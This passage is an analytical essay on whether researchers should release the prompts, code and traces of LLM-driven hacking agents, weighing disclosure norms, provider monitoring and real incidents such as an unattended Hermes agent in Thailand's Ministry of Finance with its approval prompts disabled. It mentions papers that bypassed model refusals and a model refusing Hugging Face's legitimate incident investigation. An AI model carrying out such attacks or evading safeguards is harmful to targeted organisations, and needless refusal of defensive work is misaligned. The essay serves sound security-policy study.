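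Released code saves an attacker more work when more of the agent's success comes from the scaffold. In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer and colleagues describe an agent for attacking networks of several machines. The model gives broad orders, such as scanning a network, and the scaffold turns them into commands. On 40 test networks the team built, leading models using the best existing techniques mostly failed at such attacks. With the new scaffold, even a small model, Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks. The scaffold mattered more than the size of the model, and a successful attack cost at most $15 in model fees.

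Much of the success of the Illinois system of cooperating agents also depended on its scaffold. In a later version of the June 2024 paper, which reports lower success rates than the original, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues removed the planning structure and launched the specialist agents at random. The success rate per run fell from 18% to about 1.4%. An attacker who had only the paper would have to rebuild the planning structure.

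Some researchers object that another group will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, and suggest that researchers ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for setting a norm, but it doesn't make one author's restraint any more effective while others publish, as many of the researchers in Happe and Cito's audit did.

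### Warning people without giving them the tool

Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication can help defenders by giving them ideas for a solution or by sounding the alarm. The result alone is enough to sound the alarm. When Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could exploit one-day vulnerabilities from their public descriptions, website owners could conclude that they should install patches sooner, without seeing the prompt. But people who build detection software also need to know how an agent's attack differs from a person's, and traces would help them learn this.

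A warning is also redundant if defenders already know about the danger, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. In early 2024, it was news that an agent could exploit real software without human help, but after two more years and dozens of papers, it no longer is. A paper's headline result therefore helps defenders less than it used to, and more of the paper's value to them lies in the details its authors might withhold.

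### Time to prepare

Authors who withhold an agent can release it later, but they can't take back one they have published, because anyone may have kept a copy. Limits built into the code offer little protection, since, as Happe and colleagues note, open code also shows attackers how to remove them. Because release is irreversible, authors who are unsure how dangerous an agent is have good reason to wait, though the reason is weaker if nobody revisits the decision.

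Defenders also need some way to use the delay. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and limited public access to it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could use the model. According to Happe and colleagues, Mozilla reported 423 security fixes that month, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Mythos accounted for 271 fixes in a single Firefox release. Mozilla benefited from the restriction because it had the model while most attackers did not. Defenders get no such head start from a prompt that stays on a researcher's computer.

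### Why a patch doesn't stop an agent

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure customs differ between fields because defenders can respond more easily in some than in others. Software flaws are the classic case for publishing because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to many users. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only fully effective remedy he knew of was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

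AI is closer to locks than to software in this respect, Shevlane and Dafoe argue. They conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. (They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so a release that harms security might still be worthwhile.)

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for withholding applies only partly to hacking agents. They were thinking of AI that exploits human habits, such as the artificial speech criminals had used to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. A hacking agent attacks computers, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider the easiest systems to patch.

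Publishing an exploit shows the vendor which flaw to repair. A general hacking agent can try another flaw after one is patched, and many owners install patches late. Defenders can run the agent on their own systems to find the flaws first, but otherwise they have only the advice they already had, which is to patch everything faster. Authors therefore have some reason to be more cautious with an agent than with an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch.

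### Agents that improve after release

A published hacking agent can become more dangerous over time, whereas an exploit becomes less dangerous as people install the patch. Happe and colleagues stress that anyone can replace the model in a published scaffold with a newer one, and that the scaffold's author can't prevent this. They imagine a tool whose safeguards are adequate at release, until a user or the provider swaps in a stronger model that can get around them. The same tool can then do things its author could not have foreseen.

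Something like this has happened to the abilities of existing agents, if not to their safeguards. Cochise's reported success rates rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the new generation of models that came out from around November 2025.

A prototype's poor results therefore don't settle the question of harm, although Happe and colleagues find that authors often cite them as if they did. Nine of the 54 papers in the audit mentioned that future models would change how well the agent worked, but only two acknowledged that the potential for abuse would also grow.

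This argument only partly supports secrecy. If an agent's success depends mostly on having a better model, attackers can put that model into a simple scaffold of their own, and the withheld scaffold would have saved them little work. Incalmo's results suggest that a good scaffold can help a great deal, but mainly by making up for weaknesses in the models of 2025. By the same reasoning, release would never become safe, since there will probably always be a better model to come.

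Happe and colleagues think the lack of reliable safeguards justifies discussing proportionate restrictions on access, at least until defenders are better prepared or better controls exist. They don't call for blanket secrecy, and two of the three authors published Cochise themselves.

### How two earlier disputes ended

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011, a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government planned to give those details to scientists who needed them, but it had no system for doing so.

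In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and dropped its objection, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

Altered flu could do far more harm than a hacking agent, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. But few people have the laboratory needed to use a flu paper. Happe and colleagues point out that it costs very little to start misusing an LLM, so many more people could use a published agent.

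OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019. In February, it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and released larger versions over the following months. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that the delay was too long compared with software disclosure, where researchers often wait only about a month. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

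The lack of misuse might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Neither dispute shows that withholding prevented an attack. But in both cases the delay ended within a year and outsiders got the full material. The Illinois group made no such promise about its prompts.

### What a provider can do with a warning

Happe and colleagues call the usual disclosure procedure practically infeasible for a hacking agent that has no particular target, and compare building such an agent to teaching students how to test systems. The nearest equivalent to a software vendor is the company that supplies the model. It can monitor what customers send and receive for signs of the attack, make the model refuse such requests, and restrict the accounts of people who keep trying. It could also reserve advanced security work for customers in a trusted access programme.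 A researcher's prompt might help the provider monitor for the attack, because it could search for similar requests and test its filters on the prompt.

None of these measures fixes the problem the way a patch fixes a software bug. A model uses much the same skill to exploit a website as to find the flaw for the site's owner, so a provider can't remove one ability and leave the other intact. Refusals also affect defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's security safeguards made it refuse. The company turned instead to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

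Warning a provider does little to stop attackers who use open-weight models. Nobody monitors a model that runs on an attacker's own computer, and users can remove its safeguards. Such models used to be too weak for autonomous hacking, but Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small ones achieved competitive results.

A model provider receives requests from all its customers and can notice when many accounts begin to send similar ones. A researcher sees only what happens in the lab, and a website's owner sees only the attacks on that site. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on abuse of their models, and OpenAI's June 2025 report described attackers who were beginning to look into LLM-driven penetration testing. Researchers outside the company could not have observed this directly.

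Each provider sees only its own customers, however, and an attacker can switch to another provider. The Incalmo team, whose agent works with a variety of models, therefore notified several leading providers so that each could monitor for such attacks and build safeguards if it wished.

The audit also counts Incalmo's code as published, so researchers can notify providers without withholding anything. They could also tell a provider in advance when they will release the agent. The provider would then have time to respond, and outsiders would know when they could check the work.

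### Why the wait may have no end

Researchers can publish an ordinary vulnerability once the vendor has patched it, and a prompt that gets past refusals once the provider has blocked it by changing the model or its filters. But if they find that the model is good at hacking, the next model will probably be better at it, so the reason for waiting will remain.

OpenAI's April 2024 request had no public end date. In the later version of the June paper, Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI asked them to keep their agents confidential. They withheld both the code and the prompts, and also gave no end date.

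Happe and Cito want a common practice under which providers get enough time to add safeguards before a new attack becomes widely known. They don't say how much time is enough. Authors could set a date or name a condition, such as the provider confirming that it has updated its filters. Readers could then at least tell when a delay had lasted longer than the authors intended.

### The provider's own interest

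A provider that asks for secrecy has a stake in what the public learns. News that its model can hack real software when others can't might worry regulators, but it could also impress customers. The provider might also prefer to keep full traces private because they could reveal that its safeguards did nothing, or that the model's success was less impressive than reported. There is no evidence that OpenAI had such motives in 2024, but readers who don't know its reasons can't rule them out.

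Software vendors have a similar conflict of interest, because a flaw that nobody hears about does not damage their reputation. Researchers can limit the problem by setting a publication deadline or involving an independent coordinator such as CERT/CC. That is harder when the company can close the accounts their research depends on. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people keep flaws secret because they fear a ban, or prosecution for breaking a company's terms of use.

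A provider may also keep a warning to itself. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore leave other companies' customers unprotected.

### Who reports what, and where

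Only three of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited mention telling a provider about dangerous capabilities. Two are from the Illinois group and the third describes Incalmo. In nine other papers, including Happe and Cito's own from 2023, the authors bypassed a model's refusals and didn't mention telling the provider, though some may have done so privately.

On this evidence, providers hear about the wrong findings. They can often respond to a bypass by changing the model or a filter, but they can't do much about a model's general skill. Providers therefore lose more from the nine papers that mention no notice than they gain from the three notices.

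In 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Longpre proposed a common way to report flaws in AI systems. AI companies would let outsiders probe their models, and the outsiders would have a way to disclose their findings publicly. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) on social media, where anyone could use them. Others told only one company about a jailbreak that might affect many companies.

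Longpre and several of his co-authors followed this up with the survey in *FLARE-AI*, which covers 12 reporting systems. Four of them belong to model providers:

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes |
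| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug-reporting programmes for other organisations. All four channels accept reports only about the provider's own systems, and the rules on what counts can be narrow. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them through its programme. A researcher whose agent hacks websites with an ordinary model and no jailbreak has found neither a conventional vulnerability nor an incident, and might not know which form to use. Many AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know about the reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This may explain some of the silence in the audit.

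A provider also needs to know when the researcher intends to publish. People who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that this date is critical for deciding which ones to address first. Of the 12 systems, only Google's and CERT/CC's collect it.

FLARE-AI is a single form that can send a report to several providers and coordinators at once. It has six required fields and accepts every kind of flaw or hazard, so a report about a hacking agent would probably qualify. One of its opening questions is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or providers to respond faster. Reporters choose who receives the report and can also download it without sending it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues ask policymakers to consider how disclosure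 timelines, which set how long reporters wait before publishing, balance researchers' incentives against preventing harm.

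## The case for publishing prompts, code and traces

People who favour open release dispute that secrecy is the cautious choice. They argue that defenders need the materials, that criminals probably have similar tools already, that nobody should base policy on results outsiders can't check, and that free tools protect organisations with little money. These arguments support publishing different artifacts. Defenders could learn a good deal from traces alone, but outsiders checking the results also need the prompts and test systems, and organisations testing their own networks need working code.

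### What security researchers already publish

Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw at once, arose in the early 2000s. Vendors were often delaying publication or threatening to sue people who reported flaws, according to *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025). Many researchers now give vendors time to respond but set a strict deadline. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days for a patch and publishes the details 30 days after the patch comes out. Vendors can ask for 14 more days, but if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days.

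Researchers and security companies also commonly publish attack tools. Anyone can download sqlmap, which automates a type of attack on databases, or gobuster, which guesses the addresses of pages on a website. Researchers and companies are more careful with command-and-control software, which testers use to control machines they have secretly broken into, because ransomware gangs could use it too. Sellers of commercial products such as Cobalt Strike often check a buyer's background, although free alternatives such as Sliver and Mythic exist.

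Happe puts hacking agents in the same class as sqlmap, as general tools that don't contain an exploit for one particular flaw and weren't designed for covert use. On this view, researchers should report any new flaw an agent finds to the vendor, but they can publish the prompts and scaffold. Fang and colleagues also appealed to custom when they withheld their code in February 2024, but they cited a custom closer to how researchers treat an exploit for an unpatched flaw, because they disagree with Happe about what a hacking agent resembles.

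Older tools are an imperfect precedent. Metasploit, an openly published framework for running exploits, gave many more people access to them. But as Happe and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on ethics, it had a fixed collection of modules and a person chose the targets. The function that most resembled a hacking agent was a module that exploited systems automatically. Happe and colleagues note in their paper on the Linux agent that Metasploit's developers dropped this module in 2011 because it was outside the framework's scope, nobody maintained it, and it damaged systems in its default mode. The developers were not trying to stop criminals when they removed it.

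### What defenders could learn

In April 2024, Rohlf wrote that hiding the Illinois materials would only leave "good actors" without information they need to defend their systems. Happe and colleagues gave a similar reason for releasing their Linux agent with its test machines and logs, saying that defenders could run the tests themselves or study the traces to prepare.

The Linux logs record habits that a monitoring program might recognise. The models never changed the working directory in the runs the team observed, and they kept repeating nearly identical commands. Some attacks depended on a scheduled job that ran once a minute. A human tester set up a file that would change when the job had run and watched it, whereas the models periodically retried the attack.

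*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* draws on the attacks in its logs to recommend decoy accounts for company networks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so any attempt to log in to one is a warning. In one run, the agent obtained encrypted login data for a user called missandei, cracked the password offline and logged in. A decoy with the same weakness could have exposed the attack at that point.

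Rohlf's own article contains an objection to the claim that defenders need these materials. He writes that good defence never relies on knowing which tool or exploit an attacker uses. If that is right, defenders need the Illinois prompts much less than he suggests. The enterprise-network study partly supports this objection, because it found that agents attack much as human testers do. Apart from the decoys, it recommends ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and disabling old protocols. The habits recorded in the Linux logs may also disappear as models improve.

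Defenders who run an agent against their own network avoid this problem, because they can repair the weaknesses it finds whichever tool an attacker would have used. To run the agent, they need the scaffold and prompts more than the traces. But papers that cite defence as their purpose don't always give defenders practical help. Happe surveyed the papers on 15 prototypes and found that nine justified the work as helping defenders prepare, but only three gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or built suggestions for repairs into the prototype.

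### Whether attackers need the help

Rohlf advises people to assume that criminals already have similar tools. Two months earlier, he pointed out that the attacks in the February paper were not new and that tools such as sqlmap had automated some of them for years. He thought publishing the prompts and details of the test sites was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Zhang and colleagues, who built a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, also defend open release. They cite an argument that restrictions can hurt law-abiding people more than criminals, who may buy an equivalent tool on the black market. Happe quotes this passage with approval.

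In their Linux paper, Happe and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer contain the threat because darknet operators already use LLMs. But their evidence didn't cover hacking agents. The products they describe were for writing malicious code or deceiving people, and they knew of no autonomous hacking agent for sale on the darknet, though they expected one to appear eventually. Rohlf recommends that defenders assume the worst about what criminals have, which is prudent, but authors deciding whether to publish need to know what their release would add.

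Happe and Cito also defend Cochise by arguing that malicious users typically pick up ready-made tools rather than build their own, so a small, readable prototype should mainly benefit researchers and defenders. But a working agent that anyone can download is also a ready-made tool. According to Happe and colleagues, someone used an open-source agent scaffold to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance in July 2026.

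### Evidence for claims that shape policy

Rohlf also worried about regulation. He assumed that the Illinois researchers had acted in good faith, but he ended both of his reviews with a warning about publishing such claims without data, which he feared would reinforce a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cyber security and must be controlled. He suspected that the April agent had relied on public exploits, but he couldn't check without the unpublished materials. If it had, the result would be weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could do by itself, and perhaps less useful for deciding whether governments should restrict such models.

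Security researchers have reason to fear badly drafted controls. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list. Critics said the change would hinder routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. Happe and colleagues recount that the United States declined to implement the rule as first written after a backlash from researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors, and that the rule's scope was later narrowed. This episode helps explain why Rohlf would want strong evidence before anyone proposed new controls, although unverified research did not cause it.

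Zhang and colleagues argue for publication on scientific grounds. In the passage Happe quotes, they concede that publishing code and data doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result, since the authors may have made mistakes, but they add that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". They also want other researchers to be able to build on their code.

Policymakers could get much of this benefit if a few independent experts examined the materials in confidence. The public would have to trust those experts, but criminals would not get the prompts. An unverified warning can also turn out to be right. Rohlf denied the danger only for the models of 2024, and later models are far more capable. Happe and colleagues report that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

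Rohlf's demand for data should also apply to reassuring claims. He asserted that LLMs could help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, but gave no measurements.

### Security tests for organisations with little money

Professional penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, are expensive. Happe and colleagues compared the cost of human testing with that of their Linux agent. One version solved eight of the 12 test cases without hints, at $1.54 in model fees per successful exploit. A human tester solved nine, at $5.89 per exploit in salary alone or $17.67 at the price a customer would pay.

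Testing company networks with agents has also become cheaper. The agent in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* cost an average of $11.58 an hour. When Happe and Cito ran the 2026 version of Cochise on the same practice network with Gemini-3-Flash, a cheaper model, the average was $1.75 an hour. In three of five runs, the agent took over all three of the network's domains (groups of accounts and machines managed together). The earlier paper expresses the hope that such agents will eventually give companies and non-profits with small budgets access to testing.

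Besides paying model fees, though, an organisation needs someone to run the agent safely and fix the flaws it finds. That is hard without security staff. Happe and Cito warn that an exploit can crash the system under test and that password attacks can lock people out of their accounts. They describe Cochise as research infrastructure and don't recommend it for this purpose. Small organisations could also buy automated tests from a company that keeps its agent private, such as Amazon, which began selling them in March 2026.

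Cheap testing can also move costs to other people. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, used to find that about 15% of the security reports they received were valid. In 2025, as LLM-written reports flooded in, the figure fell to 5%, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports later improved so much that, as Happe and colleagues recount, the maintainers were spending several hours a day on good ones. That is better for cURL's users, but it still leaves the maintainers with more work. (These reports came from LLM users in general, and nobody has traced them to published hacking agents.)

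### How the Vienna group's releases have been useful

The TU Wien researchers have followed their own advice. They published the Linux agent along with its test machines and recorded runs. They released the enterprise-network agent's code and logs, together with their analysis of the logs, and printed the prompts in an appendix.

The main prompt for the enterprise-network agent helps readers judge the agent's behaviour. It points the agent to a file of possible usernames, explains the awkward syntax of several tools and tells it to avoid locking accounts. In one run, the agent split its list of users into smaller groups and spread out its password guesses between other tasks. Someone who saw only the trace might credit the model with unusual caution. The prompt, which *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* also mentions in a footnote at this point, shows that the authors had asked for it.

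The logs also record many failures, including invalid commands, which made up about 36% of the agent's total. Sometimes the planning component told the component that runs commands to crack a password without passing on the encrypted password. The authors suggested a shared store of findings as one remedy, and the 2026 version of Cochise includes such a store. They could have made this repair without publishing their logs, but another team with a similar design could use the published logs to avoid the same mistake.

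So far, the evidence that the Vienna group's releases have helped other researchers is encouraging but thin. The PentestGPT team, whose task-list format the group had borrowed for its own agent, later compared its system with an earlier version of Cochise. Happe and Cito count this as a sign of demand for simple, reusable agents. But when they released the new version in 2026, they could not yet report any independent use of it. It is also unclear whether outsiders have found errors in the group's logs.

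### From open tools to restricted access

Happe and Cito have become more cautious about hacking agents since 2025. That year, Happe accepted that an autonomous agent could do more damage than an older tool, but argued for adding safeguards, such as having a person approve its actions, instead of keeping the tool secret. In their 2026 ethics paper with Jasmin Wachter, they still recommend human approval but call it "a safety measure, not a security one". Approval can stop a well-meaning user from causing an accident, but it does nothing against deliberate misuse, because a criminal will simply approve the attack.

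A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs to find faults, may discover something unexpected, but its findings do no damage by themselves. Happe and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably predict what a hacking agent will do, what effects its actions will have or who will be able to use it. Limits in one of these areas used to make up for uncertainty in another, but the researchers think this no longer works when all three are uncertain at once.

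They therefore discuss proportionate restrictions on access to both models and tools. They say researchers who develop attacks and defences together should put the attacking components behind controlled access. They also write that makers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence, even though this goes against the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure.

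The three authors still favour open-weight models because defenders can use and inspect them, but they recommend that companies keep models with offensive abilities closed and verify who uses them. Happe and Cito released Cochise the same year, giving as one reason that providers are increasingly restricting access to the models it uses.

This defence is weaker for small models that attackers can run themselves. No provider controls access to them, and Incalmo's results suggest that a published scaffold may supply more of the agent's ability.

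## Whether withholding keeps anything from attackers

Authors who withhold a prompt or scaffold assume that attackers would gain something from it. The April 2024 paper on one-day vulnerabilities contains evidence for and against this. Fang and colleagues note that their agent took only 91 lines of code, which they take as a sign of how simple such agents are to build. If they are right, a competent attacker could write an equivalent in a day or two, and secrecy protects very little. But they also suspect that another team's agent did worse mainly because of its prompt. If prompts matter that much, withholding them keeps something useful from attackers but also hides the part of the experiment that outsiders most need to check.

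### What the April experiment can settle

In tests that varied the model and the CVE description, the agent did well only when it had both GPT-4 and the description. Neither was secret, since anyone could pay for GPT-4 and look up a CVE entry.

Fang and colleagues did not test a plainer prompt, so their paper doesn't show how much of the 87% depended on the wording they withheld. The closest evidence is from their February experiment on home-made websites, where GPT-4 could no longer exploit any of the hard vulnerabilities without its detailed instructions. This suggests that an agent needed a detailed prompt in early 2024, but it doesn't show that the agent needed the one they withheld. An attacker would also write a detailed prompt, and could start from the published outline.

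A good prompt may therefore have been both essential and fairly easy to write. If so, withholding it would have delayed an attacker by some days of trial and error.

### Why a checker needs more than an attacker

An attacker can use any agent that works, but checking a published result requires the agent that produced it. Suppose somebody rebuilt the April agent with a worse prompt and it succeeded in 20% of runs instead of 40%. At $3.52 a run, a successful exploit would cost $17.60 instead of $8.80, which is still less than the $25 the authors estimated for a human expert. An attacker could pay the difference, but somebody checking the result wouldn't know whether the original 40% was right.

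Attackers can also choose their targets. Someone checking the results has to attempt all 15 vulnerabilities, including the one in Iris, the web application with the awkward menus, where the April agent failed. An attacker could skip it. An attacker can also keep rewriting the prompt until an attack succeeds, but a checker who did that would be fitting the agent to the test.

Withholding a prompt usually hinders people trying to replicate the results more than it hinders attackers. One exception is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. If an attacker tries to find a replacement by trial and error, the provider may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

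Another is a large scaffold. Happe and Cito counted 597 lines of core code in an early release of Cochise, 1,822 in the current PentestGPT and 4,902 in Incalmo. They warn that line counts are only a rough guide to how hard a program is to inspect or modify. Even so, the argument that anyone could rebuild the agent is much weaker for Incalmo than for a 91-line program.

People who couldn't write even 91 lines themselves would gain most from finished code. But Happe and colleagues observe that non-experts can now ask an LLM to write attack tools, a practice known as vibe-coding. Attackers can also download another team's agent, since 21 of the 54 papers audited by Happe and Cito came with code.

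### Attacks with open agents

For some years there was little sign that criminals used agents. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between February 2024 and June 2025. According to these reports, attackers mostly used LLMs to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages. But in July 2026, evidence emerged of an agent operating inside a government network.

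The security company Hunt.io and the independent researcher Bob Diachenko describe the case in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). They found a server in Hong Kong on which the attackers had left three folders open to the internet. Between 9 and 13 July, Hunt.io and Diachenko collected 585 files from the server, including malicious programs, stolen passwords and logs from an agent called Hermes. They told the Thai authorities on 15 July and waited seven days before publishing.

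The logs show Hermes examining machines on the ministry's network and searching a folder of office documents and personnel records. The operator had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve dangerous commands. Hunt.io and Diachenko conclude that the operator got into several of the ministry's systems and that Hermes largely drove the attack. But they could not determine how the operator first got in, and they found no evidence that any files left the network. The five files in the folder of Hermes results were all about exploring machines the operator could already reach. The logs therefore establish that the agent helped with an intrusion, but not that it broke into the ministry by itself.

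Happe and colleagues correctly cite this attack as misuse of an open-source scaffold. But Hermes is a widely used agent, not a hacking agent from a research paper, so no policy on hacking research would have kept it from the attackers. Hermes was released in February 2026, and by July over 140,000 users had starred it on GitHub.

They could probably have managed without it, too. Their server also held a custom program for controlling Windows and Linux machines, and scripts tailored to the ministry's internal systems. People with those skills could have written a simple scaffold or done the agent's work by hand, though more slowly. They were too skilled to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a published tool but could not have made it.

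Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another attacker who used Hermes, with DeepSeek as the main model. It learned of the operation because the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, exposing its session logs and configuration. The attacker used several AI platforms. The logs show that an open agent took part in real attacks, but not what the attacker would have done without it.

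Attackers have also used an agent with a model that its provider controls. Trend Micro, another security company, describes a campaign in which the intruders worked mainly through a command-line agent connected to Anthropic's Claude. The agent sent their prompts to the model and ran the commands that came back. Many scaffolds can do that, so the intruders could probably have replaced the agent easily, though replacing Claude might have been harder.

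The fourth case is JadePuffer, also from July 2026. Happe and colleagues call it the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by an LLM. They do not say which scaffold the criminals used, so the case gives no evidence either way about published hacking agents.

Both attackers who used Hermes chose a ready-made agent, although at least the one in Thailand could probably have built one. This supports part of the case for withholding. If a research group released an agent much better at hacking than Hermes, attackers might well switch to it.

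The lack of a research agent in the Hermes cases also doesn't show that criminals avoid such agents. Investigators identified Hermes because both attackers exposed their own files. A victim usually sees the commands that reach its machines, but many different scaffolds could produce the same commands. Someone could use a published hacking agent for months without anyone tracing the attacks to it.

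Popular tools can also make attackers easier to find. The Hermes web interface identifies itself in a distinctive way, which Hunt.io and Diachenko used to search the internet for other copies. Their search returned about 5,900 records from the previous month, though it doesn't separate criminals from the many people who use Hermes lawfully. An attacker with a private scaffold would not have appeared in the results.

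### How much depends on the model

Whether attackers would prefer a released hacking agent to a general one depends on how much the released agent's scaffold adds. Happe and colleagues say that Cochise improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models, and they cite the 2026 paper on Cochise. That factor does not appear in the paper, but the paper's results can be compared with those of the 2025 study *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, which used the same practice network.

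| | Cochise in 2025 | Cochise in 2026 | Cochise in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | o1 for planning, GPT-4o for commands | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Runs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Accounts taken over per hour | 0.9 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Model fees per account | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |

By this measure, the agent took over accounts about 17 times as fast with Gemini and 41 times as fast with Claude. The range of 16 to 25 may come from a different measure or other runs.

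As well as using newer models, Happe and Cito had rebuilt the scaffold and added the shared store of findings. Running the 2025 scaffold with the 2026 models would separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffold, but nobody has published such a run.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of skill, because an agent that gets one step further can collect dozens at once. Each run in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* took over one to three accounts. In 2026, every run captured at least one whole domain, and the server that manages a domain holds the login data for all its accounts. The agent has clearly become better at hacking, but the 41-fold increase in accounts doesn't show by how much.

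The effect of the model is easier to see when the scaffold stays the same. With the 2026 scaffold, Claude took over accounts 2.4 times as fast as Gemini, but the rates varied so much between runs that five runs each give only a rough estimate. The difference was more extreme in the April 2024 experiment, where only GPT-4 succeeded at all. Fang and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 and the open-source models were much worse at using tools. A better prompt might have helped those models a little, but the researchers didn't try one.

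In experiments, changing the scaffold while keeping the same model can have an equally large effect. The system that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely succeeded without its planning structure, and Incalmo's scaffold made even a small model effective.

General-purpose coding agents, which write and run programs for software developers, are an obvious substitute for a withheld scaffold. Happe and Cito tried one, mini-SWE-agent, on their practice network. It made the initial break-in but did not carry out a multi-stage attack on further machines. They point out that it has nothing like Cochise's planner to manage a long attack. These pilot runs have no published figures and are weak evidence, but they suggest that a specialised scaffold still helps.

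A hacking agent may not need to add much code to a general coding agent. The current PentestGPT has 1,822 core lines, not counting Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent it runs on. Claude Code, which programmers already use, handles the basic work of running the model and its tools, so PentestGPT's developers didn't have to write that part. An attacker could do the same and would have to write only the parts specific to hacking.

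Other comparisons can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests an old version of PentestGPT, which runs on Kimi K2.5 and needs a person to carry out its suggestions, and a new version, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and works alone. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the paper does not attribute the difference between the versions to either one. It also tests each version with and without an added memory component, which is a fairer way to measure what a piece of scaffold contributes.

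The experiments suggest that a scaffold matters most when a model is nearly good enough to succeed. The weakest models of 2024 failed with or without one, while the strongest models of 2026 can take over a practice network with about 600 lines of code around them. If this is right, withholding a simple scaffold for a leading model protects little, because the model is harder to get than the scaffold, especially where providers reserve their strongest models for vetted users. There is more reason to withhold a scaffold that makes a cheap or downloadable model capable of serious attacks.

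Withholding a prompt probably also gives less protection as models improve. An attacker in 2026 has little use for a prompt written for the GPT-4 of early 2024, since newer models do far better with simple instructions, but anyone who wants to check the 87% result still needs the original prompt.

### The missing experiment

These experiments compare agents with other agents, but the argument over withholding is about what people could do with a released scaffold that they couldn't do without it. Nobody seems to have measured that.

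Researchers could measure whether withholding hinders attackers by using security students and junior testers as stand-ins. They would randomly divide the participants into three groups. The first would receive only the published paper, the second the paper and the prompt, and the third the complete code. Each participant would have the same model and budget, and two days to take over an isolated network with planted weaknesses. The researchers would record how many participants succeeded, how long they took and what they spent.

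All three groups should be allowed to use the web, other open hacking agents and general agents such as Hermes. Real attackers have these alternatives, so a study without them would exaggerate how much the release helps attackers. The agent must be one that nobody outside the research team has seen, or the first group could download it. The best time for such a study is therefore shortly before the team decides whether to publish.

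The study would need more participants than most research on hacking agents could easily recruit. If 30% succeeded with the paper alone and 60% with the code, each group would need about 42 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the figures were 40% and 50%, each group would need nearly 390.

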